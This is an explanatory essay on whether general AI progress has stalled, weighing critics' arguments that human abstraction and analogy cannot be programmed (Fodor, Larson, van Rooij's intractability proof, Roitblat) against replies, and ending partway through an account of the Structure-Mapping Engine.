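# Has general-purpose AI stalled? Abstraction, analogy and the limits of current methods

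## The two claims, and what abstraction and analogy are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people need intelligence to do, such as using language or solving unfamiliar problems. Abstraction was one of the field's first goals. In 1955 John McCarthy and colleagues proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College to find out, among other things, how machines could "form abstractions and concepts". Mitchell (2021) quotes that proposal in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* and reports that every topic in it was still open nearly seven decades later.

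The larger goal is general intelligence, the capacity to handle the whole range of problems that people can, including ones nobody prepared them for. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* (Scientific American, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI with the "flexibility and resourcefulness of human intelligence". Critics of the field have long made two claims about that goal. One is that progress towards it has stalled. The other is that nobody can program an equivalent of the human ability to form abstractions and compare concepts. Each claim has several versions, and evidence that refutes one version may not refute another.

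### How current systems learn

Almost all the systems in dispute use machine learning. The programmer writes a procedure for learning from examples rather than rules for the task. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units. As Mitchell points out, such a network has to learn a capacity for abstraction, typically from a large training set.

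A large language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict text, using a very large body of writing. This stage is called pretraining. Further training, called post-training, then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Reasoning models are language models that have learned during post-training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes them as generating and comparing several outcomes before selecting a final answer. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the same international report, improvements now come increasingly from post-training. The early critics, by contrast, were mostly writing about ever larger amounts of pretraining.

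Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, but a high score can be misleading. Mitchell gives the example of RAVEN, a set of 70,000 visual puzzles in which the solver picks the missing figure from eight candidates. Its makers created each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right one, so the most common shape, shading and size among the candidates identified the answer. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the candidates without the puzzles themselves, and it scored about 90%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

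### Concepts, abstraction and analogy

Cognitive scientists usually define a concept as a mental representation that refers to something in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the thought that birds fly, which combines the concepts of birds and flying. The entry also ties concepts to deliberate conscious thought, which makes the definition hard to apply to a machine. Researchers who study animals have a similar difficulty, and they often ask the more modest question of whether an animal's behaviour generalises across a whole category. Most tests of AI systems also check for this kind of generalisation.

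Abstraction is forming or using a concept that keeps what several cases share and drops their particulars. Mitchell's example is "bridge". In 2021, a vision system could label a photograph of the Golden Gate as a bridge. People also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song, ants that form a bridge, and a bridge across the gender gap, and they can say what is on either side of that gap. The shared concept is something that joins two sides of a gap, without the steel, water or road. "Abstraction" has other uses too. *A Taxonomic Analysis of Abstraction*, an article in Perspectives on Psychological Science, distinguishes attending to only some attributes of a thing from having an idea that applies to many instances, and both from the sense in which a concept is abstract because it has no material referent.

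An analogy is a match between two situations based on the relations within each, and people use it to carry an inference from one to the other. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are similar. Electric current is like water in a pipe because current depends on voltage and resistance much as water flow depends on pressure and pipe width, though a wire looks nothing like plumbing. Conversely, a dishwasher may look like a clothes dryer, but their mechanical and causal relations are quite different (Gentner and Smith, 2012).

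The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the simple form of an analogical inference. A source *S* resembles a target *T* in certain known respects, and *S* has a further feature *Q*, so *T* plausibly has *Q* or something like it. The conclusion is not guaranteed. On Gentner's account, though, the comparison reliably makes the shared structure stand out, so the learner may store it as an abstract schema for later use. Analogy is therefore one way people acquire abstractions.

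### A worked example: abc, abd, xyz

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, devised a miniature world of letter strings for studying abstraction and analogy. One of its problems has become a standard example: if **abc** becomes **abd**, what does **xyz** become?

Most people see the first change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor in the alphabet". Applied to **ijk**, that rule gives **ijl**, which satisfies almost everyone. Applied to **xyz**, the rule fails because z has no successor. Mitchell (2001) reports in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* that most people then answer **xya**, but in Hofstadter's alphabet a does not follow z. He excluded that answer to force solvers to look at the strings again. Hofstadter and Gabora (1989), in *Synopsis of the Workshop on Humor and Cognition*, call the impasse "the snag".

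One way past it is to answer **xyd**, using the rule "replace the rightmost letter by d". This answer keeps the position of the change and the new letter, but it loses the relation that made d a natural replacement for c, since d is the next letter after c and has no such connection with z. Hofstadter and Gabora liken the same move in the **ijk** problem to an old joke. An American boasts that anyone may stand outside the White House and shout "Down with Reagan!", and a Russian replies that people are just as free to shout "Down with Reagan!" outside the Kremlin. The Russian's version keeps the name but loses the relation between protesters and their own government.

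The other answer is **wyz**. The string **abc** is at the beginning of the alphabet and **xyz** is at the end, so the two are mirror images. The a then corresponds to the z, and the c to the x. Left and right swap, as do successor and predecessor, so the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and x turns into w. A single description now covers both changes: the string is at one edge of the alphabet, and the letter farthest from that edge moves one step farther away. This is the relation **wyz** preserves. It is also an abstraction, since it mentions no particular letter and no left or right, and we would not have found it by looking at either string alone. Hofstadter calls replacing one concept with a related one to make an analogy work "conceptual slippage", and he and Mitchell built a program, Copycat, to model it.

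No rule of logic makes **wyz** correct and **xyd** wrong. Solvers have also defended **xy** (drop the z) and **xyy** (if z has no successor, take its predecessor). Hofstadter and Gabora observe that relatively few people come up with **wyz**, though most agree that it is the most satisfying answer once they have seen the possibilities. A machine that misses it has therefore done no worse than most people. Other answers partly succeed, such as **dyz**, where the solver sees that x is the letter to change but replaces it with a literal d.

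Both halves of the problem concern the alphabet, so it hardly tests far analogy, which holds between situations that look unlike each other and come from different subjects. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests for far analogy with 200 puzzles. In one, the solver sees only coloured squares on a grid and has to recognise melting. Teal squares touching red ones become blue, as ice touching hot water becomes cold water, and the total number of squares stays the same. *ARCANA* contrasts far analogy with near analogy, which rests on surface features such as colour, shape, position and count.

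People often fail to think of far analogies unprompted. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who asked participants to argue a case by analogy after giving them scenarios that paralleled films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% retrieved and used it, compared with 30% when only the relations matched. "Humanlike" abstraction is a lower standard than perfect abstraction, and many people would not meet some of the demands that critics make of machines.

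### The versions, and what would count against them

| Version | What it amounts to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown claim | AI systems are now improving more slowly, or not at all | Comparable measurements over time that show a steady or rising rate |
| Ceiling claim | Current methods will stop short of general intelligence however far developers scale them | A generally intelligent system built by those methods; short of that, repeated success at things the claim's supporters said were out of reach |
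| Nobody has written it | No existing program abstracts and compares concepts as people do | One program that does, over a comparable range of subjects |
| Nobody can write it | No program could ever do so | The same single program |
| Training does not produce it | Models trained by current methods lack the ability | Controlled tests on unfamiliar material, with memorised answers and shortcuts ruled out |

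Neither a slowdown nor a ceiling implies the other. A quantity that grows with the logarithm of time grows more slowly every year but eventually passes any given level. An S-shaped curve speeds up through the first half of its rise but never passes its ceiling. A single high score doesn't show how fast progress is. A run of fast progress does, so it is good evidence against the slowdown claim, but it is much weaker evidence against the ceiling claim.

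The ceiling claim is hard to judge because people can disagree about what counts as "current methods". A critic might have said in 2022 that scaling up pretraining would not be enough, and a model with heavy post-training might then do what the critic thought impossible. The critic could call this a new method and claim to have been right, while the developers could call it an improvement on the old one. The only fair way to score such a claim is by the methods it covered when its author made it.

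The claims about programming depend heavily on how broad an ability they refer to. Copycat solved letter-string problems decades ago, using concepts its makers had put in by hand, and nobody took this to show that machines could abstract in general. The claim that the ability cannot be programmed needs its own argument, because even a long record of failure is poor evidence of impossibility. A trained network is itself a program, so if training does produce the ability, the impossibility claim is false. A defender could reply that "programmed" means that a person wrote out the rules. That narrower claim may well remain true, but it would no longer limit what machines can do.

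Critics often combine the two claims into one argument, that general intelligence needs abstraction, current methods do not produce it, and therefore they will fall short. Mitchell makes a more cautious version of the argument, saying that the lack of abstraction and analogy is "at least partly responsible" for the brittleness of AI systems. The first premise is the easiest to overlook, and it may be wrong, because machines sometimes achieve a result in ways that people do not. Mitchell made this point in a 2023 interview with Bennie Mols for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, noting that people believed chess required general intelligence until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

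### Early statements of the claims, 2018 to 2023

These critics were describing the systems of their day, and the record has changed greatly since, most of all in 2026. Loukides (2018), in *Why we need to think differently about AI*, wrote for the technical publisher O'Reilly that "in many respects AI seems to be stalled". He granted that AI had had successes, but said they all concerned specific, well-defined problems, while general intelligence seemed no closer than it had been a decade before. Loukides thought machine learning had too much abstraction. He called it a technique for automating abstraction, by which he meant compressing a messy world into rules that a machine can follow. Three years later, Mitchell complained that machines could hardly abstract at all. The two disagree less than it seems, since Loukides meant discarding detail and Mitchell meant extending a concept to new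 cases.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the ceiling claim alone, without claiming that progress has slowed. His essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, from about 2020, compares deep learning to heavier-than-air flight. Aircraft changed war, trade and travel, and kept improving for a century. In the comparison, human-level intelligence is on the Moon, which no winged aircraft can reach, however much it is improved. Getting there takes rockets, which work on different principles. By the test of the *S* and *T* form, the analogy illustrates Brooks's view better than it supports it. Engineers know why wings fail where there is no air, but nobody has an equivalent result for neural networks, and Brooks concedes that we do not yet know how to build human-level intelligence or how hard it will be. He also says that he held his beliefs before he came up with the analogy.

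Mitchell made the second claim in a 2021 review, writing that no current AI system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. The rest of the review treats this as a research problem and proposes ways to measure progress.

Marcus combined the two meanings of "stalled" in an essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He criticized the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had described in 2020, which are fitted formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. Marcus objected that predicting words is different from comprehension, and that such formulas are observations that might stop holding. He was tentative about a slowdown, writing that the field "may" already be meeting limits, since models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.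 He was firmer about a ceiling, arguing that deep learning would prove "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs, and that the missing part very likely included symbols, explicit codes that a program manipulates by rule. In a later interview, also with Communications of the ACM, Marcus traced the talk of diminishing returns to this essay and said it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

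His Scientific American article brings in abstraction, saying that the patterns deep learning picks up are "superficial not conceptual". One of his examples closely fits the definition of analogy. When asked for a horse riding an astronaut, Google's image generator Imagen produced astronauts riding horses. The images showed the right objects but reversed the relation between them.

By 2023 Mitchell had tried letter-string problems on GPT-3 and found, with some surprise, that it solved a few of them and had picked up the concept of a successor. But she told Communications of the ACM she was "pretty convinced" that models of the GPT type would not soon master the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles whose hidden rules the solver must infer from a few examples. She thought neural networks could in principle do it, since the brain is one, but that they would need some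 way of handling symbol-like entities, which nobody yet knew how to provide. Marcus likewise allowed that machines may someday be as smart as people, and Brooks expected some other method to succeed. Other people argued, on different grounds, that no program ever could.

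## Arguments that human comparison of concepts cannot be programmed

### Anything may be relevant

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the American philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor made the argument that bears most directly on analogy. He distinguished modules, such as those for seeing and for parsing speech, from central systems, which determine what a person believes and decides to do. A module draws on a small, fixed stock of information. Two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you measure them, because the visual module cannot use what you know about their lengths. Fodor thought psychologists could explain modules as computation. He doubted that they could do the same for central systems, which, like the confirmation of scientific theories, are both "isotropic" and "Quinean".

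Isotropic means that anything the thinker knows may turn out to be relevant. Botany could in principle bear on astronomy. Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, means that how a thinker judges a hypothesis depends on all of their beliefs taken together. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis is the simplest available by looking at it alone, because it may simplify one set of beliefs and complicate another. Fodor regarded analogy as isotropy in its purest form. Physicists used what they knew about the solar system to model the atom, and nobody could have listed astronomy beforehand among the subjects relevant to the atom.

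With some help from his later book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), the argument runs:

1. Finding an analogy may depend on anything the thinker knows, and judging it depends on the thinker's beliefs as a whole.
2. A computer program works locally. At each step it acts on a few symbols, according to their form.
3. A local procedure can take account of everything only by looking through everything, and there is never time for that.
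4. So no procedure of the kind we know how to write can draw analogies as people do.

The worry about looking through everything is a form of the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to state in logic what a robot's action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers widened the question to how any thinker knows which beliefs a new fact affects. A robot that moves a cup should revise its belief about where the cup is, but it wastes time if it must also consider the price of tea just to dismiss it as irrelevant.

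People fall well short of the ideal in the first premise. Everything they know may be relevant, but they consult very little of it, and they often choose what to consult by surface resemblance, as in Trench and Minervino's experiment with films. A program with the same weakness would be no worse than people at comparing concepts.

The premise about time is also doubtful. A search engine uses an index built in advance, so it does not reread the web for each query. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which act directly on each new input, so it has no separate list of beliefs to search. Fodor did not think that networks escaped his problem, and he had a point, since having all of its knowledge available does not ensure that a network picks out what is relevant. But experiments are needed to find out how well a given network does this, because no argument about local procedures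 settles it in advance.

Fodor's half-serious "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science" held that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will soon write the program by hand, but Fodor himself did not claim that doing so was impossible.

### Inventing a hypothesis

Erik Larson, who had founded two AI companies with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that general intelligence needs abduction, the inference from a fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, and that machines lack it. The philosopher Charles Peirce coined the term, and *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a wet lawn. Deduction goes from a cause to its certain effect: it rained, so the lawn is wet.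 Induction generalises from many wet lawns to a rule. Abduction goes from a wet lawn back to the guess that it rained. Its form is "*A* would lead to *B*; *B* is so; therefore, tentatively, *A*". This would be a fallacy as a deduction, because a sprinkler would also explain the wet lawn.

Abduction and analogy are closely related, because people often form a hypothesis by matching a puzzling case to a familiar one, as physicists did with the atom.

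Larson argues that abduction cannot be reduced to deduction or induction, and that computers are capable of only those two. Older rule-based programs use deduction, while machine learning uses induction, generalising from examples. Tech Monitor, which interviewed him about the book, recounts his use of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at nine every morning and concludes that it always will be, but has its throat cut by the farmer on Christmas Eve. Larson's contrasting example is Copernicus, who could put the Sun at the centre only by ignoring or reinterpreting centuries of data collected under the older model. More data of the same kind would not have helped him. Larson warned that the field could stall unless it came closer to general intelligence, and said that "we can only go so far with existing approaches". He was agnostic about whether computers could ever approximate human intelligence.

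The weak step in the argument is from what computers do to what they can infer. A processor follows fixed rules, but that does not make everything it prints a deduction from its data. A program may combine ideas at random and print the result as a guess. Similarly, neurons obey the laws of chemistry, but this does not limit people to thinking about chemistry.

Besides, programmers have long since automated part of abduction. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* once the evidence *e* is in:

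P(*h* | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*)

The first factor on the right is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and the second is how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. Floridi and colleagues note that a medical program can compute this for each possible illness and report the most probable explanation of the symptoms. Philosophers disagree about whether inferring the best explanation involves anything more. Igor Douven thinks a good explanation deserves extra weight that the formula leaves out. More important for Larson's argument, the formula ranks only hypotheses that somebody has already listed, and Copernicus's achievement was to add a new one.

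Language models do seem to add to the list. Asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model will suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then pick the battery. Floridi and colleagues deny that this is abduction. They argue that a model produces text by sampling likely continuations, has no concept of truth and no experience of cars, and was trained on text full of human explanations whose form it can reproduce. In their view, a person who sees smoke infers a fire in the world, whereas a model produces the word "fire" because it goes with "smoke". They add that a model will nearly always offer some explanation, where a careful person might ask for more information.

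Floridi and colleagues disagree with Larson about what machines lack. Larson thought machines could not come up with new hypotheses. Floridi and colleagues say that models do generate candidate explanations, some of them worth exploring, but fail to check them against reality. They treat the addition of checking tools as a concession that the model alone cannot reason. But scientists also rely on instruments, experiments and colleagues to check their guesses, so a fair comparison would allow models similar help. The proofs of long-open conjectures that AI systems produced in 2026 may be examples of AI both inventing hypotheses and checking them.

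Floridi and colleagues support their denial mostly by describing how the models work and by giving example dialogues they wrote for the paper. Sampling can be described without mentioning hypotheses, but so can neurons, and people still form hypotheses. Floridi and colleagues also suggest that when models outperform people, it is because the models have met many similar problems in training. This is the most useful part of their case because it can be tested with problems that no training text resembles.

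### The cost of finding the best match

Fodor's complaint about time has a mathematical counterpart. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. No NP-hard problem is known to be tractable, and most computer scientists believe that none is.

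Finding the best analogy between two situations is NP-hard in general. Suppose each situation is a set of objects with relations among them, and the best analogy pairs off the objects in the way that preserves the most relations. Three objects on each side can be paired in 6 ways, ten in 3,628,800, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. A computer checking a billion pairings a second would take 77 years to check all the pairings for twenty objects.

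A problem with many possible solutions isn't necessarily hard, since there may be a method that avoids checking them all. The proof that finding the best match is hard uses the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a network of acquaintances contains *k* people who all know one another, which is known to be NP-hard. Suppose the source of an analogy is *k* objects, each of which "knows" all the others, and the target is the network. A match that preserves every relation in the source exists exactly when the network contains *k* mutual acquaintances. So a fast method that always found the best match would also find cliques fast, and could be used to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

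The result covers all possible pairs of structures, including ones that no person would compare. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, a 2008 conference paper by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, the computer scientist Todd Wareham and colleagues, uses analogy to illustrate what makes such problems hard. An obvious possible cause is the number of objects. Once a program has paired off the objects, it can quickly check which relations carry over, so if both situations have few objects, it can try every pairing, however many relations there are. The textbook analogies are this small. There are 6 ways to pair current, voltage and resistance with flow, pressure and width, and 6 ways to pair the letters of **abc** with those of **xyz**.

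For larger cases, a program can look for a good match instead of the best one, as the best-known structure-mapping program does. But Wareham and van Rooij, with Johan Kwisthout, argued in 2011 that approximation does not make intractable Bayesian models of the mind tractable, and for some problems even a guaranteed near-best answer is hard to compute. People aren't guaranteed a near-best answer either, and few of them find the answer **wyz**. If the difficulty of matching ruled out humanlike analogy in machines, it would also rule it out in humans.

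### The cost of learning to behave like a person

In a newer result about learning, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, applies this conclusion both to cognition as a whole and to single capacities that work across an open-ended range of subjects, including "analogizing".

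They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train such a system and works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can draw error-free examples, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, from a distribution called *D*. Any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

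Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. If 2 behaviours out of 8 would be human-like, a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time, and *A* has to do better than that by the margin ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with a probability that also shrinks no faster than this. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

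The proof works by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples, each an input with a yes-or-no label, and is promised that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

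Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours. We would run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the most accurate. If a perfect program exists, the method must eventually produce one that beats chance, and if none exists, the promise means that no program can. We could therefore tell from the best score which case holds, and so solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

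Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built within the next few decades will be "decoys", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive they look. They argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in Current Directions in Psychological Science, repeats the conclusion on the grounds that engineers built every existing system in years at most, so none can realistically have the general capacities of a human being. Van Rooij and colleagues also hold that an AI that seems very human-like has not faced critical enough tests. On that view, a good test score is hardly evidence against their conclusion, so their argument depends on the proof.

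Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The informal argument takes *D* to be the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof has to allow any distribution that a fast procedure can sample from, because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything a person does. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those examples. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but leaves open whether a fast method could learn to behave like a person.

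Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing "human behaviour" throughout the proof with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition. Every step still goes through, so the proof would imply that no network can learn to label ImageNet, which a network did in 2012. It would also imply that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. A problem may be hard in general but easy in the cases that interest us. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, which is intractable in general but easy when every clause of the formula contains at most two variables.

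The proof might be repaired by finding some part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. One candidate is long calculation with pen and paper, because some calculations, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography, produce outputs that nobody can learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easy if the training data include the working on the page, and that without the working the problem becomes unnatural, like predicting messages in a code whose key is secret. He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary calculations, as opposed to ones for which somebody has already written code.

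A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to favour some patterns over others. A method whose bias suits its data can learn what a blind search could not. Convolutional networks, for example, learn photographs easily because their design suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, and he does not claim to have shown that learning it is tractable. His objection still succeeds, because the theorem is about arbitrary distributions and the conclusion about people does not follow from it.

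Taken at face value, the theorem would also rule out some human learning. It does not limit the running of a human mind, since van Rooij and colleagues allow that everything a person computes may be tractable. But children learn to behave like the people around them from far fewer examples than Dr Ingenia could draw, and the theorem covers every method of learning. If no method could do this in a reasonable time, children could not do it either. Presumably they manage because they do not face an arbitrary distribution, and because evolution has given them biases that suit a human world. (Evolution itself is no counterexample, as it had no existing behaviour to copy.) But if inborn biases make this learning feasible for children, a well-chosen design might do the same for a machine, since the theorem does not distinguish between the two cases.

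Van Rooij and colleagues similarly advise psychologists that when a theory implies people solve an intractable problem, they should revise the theory until the problem becomes tractable. By that rule, AI-by-Learning looks harder than the problem that a child or an engineer has to solve.

### The work that people still do

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues on non-mathematical grounds that current models are not on the way to general intelligence, because general intelligence includes framing a problem as well as solving it, and people do the framing for these models. He calls the human contribution "anthropogenic debt" and lists 17 items, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. He lists only one contribution from the machine, which is adjusting its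 parameters by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly nudges them in the direction that reduces the error. He compares crediting the model with intelligence to crediting a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks the last few feet.

The framing Roitblat has in mind is clearest in what psychologists call insight problems. In one, two opposite corners, both red, are cut off a checkerboard, and the solver must say whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try arrangements one after another, and a full board has over 12 million of them. Or the solver could notice that each domino covers one red square and one black, so the dominoes cannot cover the 30 red squares and 32 black ones that remain. Unlike trying arrangements, this idea settles boards of any size. Roitblat says that nobody knows a general method for finding such ideas, and suggests that analogies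 may be involved. He argues that models can report the trick because people have written about it, but could not solve an insight problem that nobody had solved before.

That prediction now looks wrong, given the conjectures that AI systems proved in 2026. Roitblat could still answer that people did much of the framing, since they posed the conjectures and a proof has a definite standard of success.

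Roitblat's lists are a poor measure of who contributed what. "Parameter adjustments" is a single entry, but it covers setting billions of numbers, and any concepts that a model has must be in those numbers. People also rely on things they didn't create. Nobody invents their own language or arithmetic, and evolution shaped the layout of the brain. Roitblat can fairly say that humanity as a whole worked these things out without outside help, and that no AI system has done anything comparable. This counts against calling today's systems fully general, but it gives no reason to think that AI's reliance on human contributions cannot shrink. Roitblat himself says that general intelligence may be achievable with inventions nobody has made yet.

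Roitblat's argument about evidence is stronger. He describes a project in which Sergii Kharagorgiev trained a network on Bongard problems, which ask what one group of drawings shares and another lacks. Kharagorgiev first turned the open question into a choice between two images, and trained the network beforehand on a million images built from 24 kinds of shape, so he did much of the abstraction himself. Roitblat concludes that inferring general intelligence from a correct answer is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. That is true if the inference is meant as a deduction. But it has the same form as inferring rain from a wet lawn, which can be a good abduction if the sprinkler has been ruled out. Inferring intelligence from a benchmark result can also be a good abduction if the tester has ruled out memorised answers, shortcuts and help from the designer.

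### A program that exists and a program somebody can find

A general reply to the claim that no program could ever compare concepts as people do is that the brain is a physical system, and a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system as closely as we like. So some program can do whatever the brain does, including analogy. The physicist David Deutsch argued this way in *Creative Blocks*, his 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, relying on a result about physics and computation he published in 1985.

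Rejecting this argument requires denying one of its premises. The mathematician Roger Penrose denies that physics is computable in the required sense, and holds that mathematical insight depends on some process that no computer could simulate. Few scientists agree with him, and the arguments above do not depend on his view. Van Rooij and colleagues explicitly assume that cognition is a form of computation.

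The reply shows only that a program exists somewhere among all possible programs, and gives no way of finding it. As Fodor put it in a line that van Rooij and colleagues quote, "Possible in principle bakes no bread". Deutsch would agree, since he thought that the field had made no progress towards general intelligence in its whole history and would make none until philosophers explained how minds create new explanations. Larson's view is similar.

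One way to find the program is for people to work out how the mind compares concepts and write that down. Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij examined this route in *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), modelling the researcher's task as inferring the processes that could have produced a system's behaviour. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science Further Problems for Mechanism* (2025) recounts their theorems, in which a fictional Dr Conjectura faces an intractable problem of abduction. This too is a result about a general problem, and real minds may be easier cases. But it is consistent with the history of hand-written accounts of human thought, which have been slow to arrive and narrow in scope.

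The other way is to train a program, which doesn't require anyone to understand the result. No one has written down adequate rules for recognising a dog in a photograph, yet networks have learned to do it. So showing that nobody can write a program doesn't show that no machine can learn it. Fodor's and Rich's arguments are mainly about writing programs. Only van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof about learning. Because they allow Dr Ingenia any method, their proof, if it worked, would also rule out writing the program from behavioural data.

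Guerzhoy points out that a sound proof of that kind would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour. This is a problem for the critics, because a complete definition, one that let a fast procedure sample typical situations and what people do in them, would already be most of a program for behaving like a person. They could avoid this by choosing a smaller part of human behaviour, such as drawing far analogies, and proving that the cases people manage are too hard to learn, but the 2024 theorem does not do that.

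## Programs written to make analogies

Since the 1960s, researchers have been writing programs that compare concepts, and several find the same analogies that people find. Anyone who argues that no program could compare concepts as people do has to account for these programs. But each handles a narrow range of material, and critics say that its makers did most of the thinking before the program ran.

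### Structure-mapping theory

The most influential of these programs, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), implements a theory of how people interpret analogies, which Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). On her account, the strength of an analogy depends on shared relations, not on how many features two things share. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no stronger than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" counts. Likewise, the fact that batteries and reservoirs both tend to be cylindrical does not strengthen the comparison between them.

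Gentner sorts the statements in a description by their form. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow". A relation connects two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation connects statements, as "causes" does in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve". In her theory, a person who interprets an analogy discards the attributes, carries the relations over from source to target, and favors relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. She calls this preference systematicity.

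Systematicity explains why, in the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system, people carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than a planet but not that it is hotter. Mass belongs to a system that also includes force, distance and motion, and nothing in that system depends on temperature. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it.

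These rules depend only on the form of the statements, so if the theory is right, one procedure should work for any subject. The theory also connects analogy with abstraction. "The atom is like the solar system" requires the reader to ignore details of a particular sun, such as its being yellow, whereas "the atom is a central force system" involves no particular objects with details to ignore. Gentner treats analogy and abstraction as ends of a continuum, along which the objects in the source become more like variables.

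### The Structure-Mapping Engine on the solar system and the atom

In *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) ran their program on Rutherford's analogy. They gave it two simplified descriptions, which amount to the following:

| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| CAUSE [GRAVITY (mass of sun, mass of planet), ATTRACTS (sun, planet)] | CAUSE [OPPOSITE-SIGN (charge of nucleus, charge of electron), ATTRACTS (nucleus, electron)] |
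| CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet) AND GREATER (mass of sun, mass of planet), REVOLVE (planet, sun)] | GREATER (mass of nucleus, mass of electron) |
| GREATER (temperature of sun, temperature of planet) | REVOLVE (electron, nucleus) |

SME begins with local matches between single statements. A relation can pair only with a relation of the same name, so ATTRACTS pairs with ATTRACTS and REVOLVE with REVOLVE. The atom's GREATER statement has two possible partners because SME can match different quantities, such as temperature and mass. SME pairs the sun with the nucleus only because they fill the same place in matching statements.

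It then merges the local matches into the largest consistent sets. A set is consistent if no item has two partners and the parts of any matched statements also match. Pairing one CAUSE with another fails this test because neither gravity nor the revolving planet has a counterpart in the atom's CAUSE statement. Three sets remain. The first pairs the sun with the nucleus, the planet with the electron, and the difference in mass with the difference in mass. The second pairs the same objects but matches the difference in temperature with the difference in mass. The third matches the sun's mass with the electron's.

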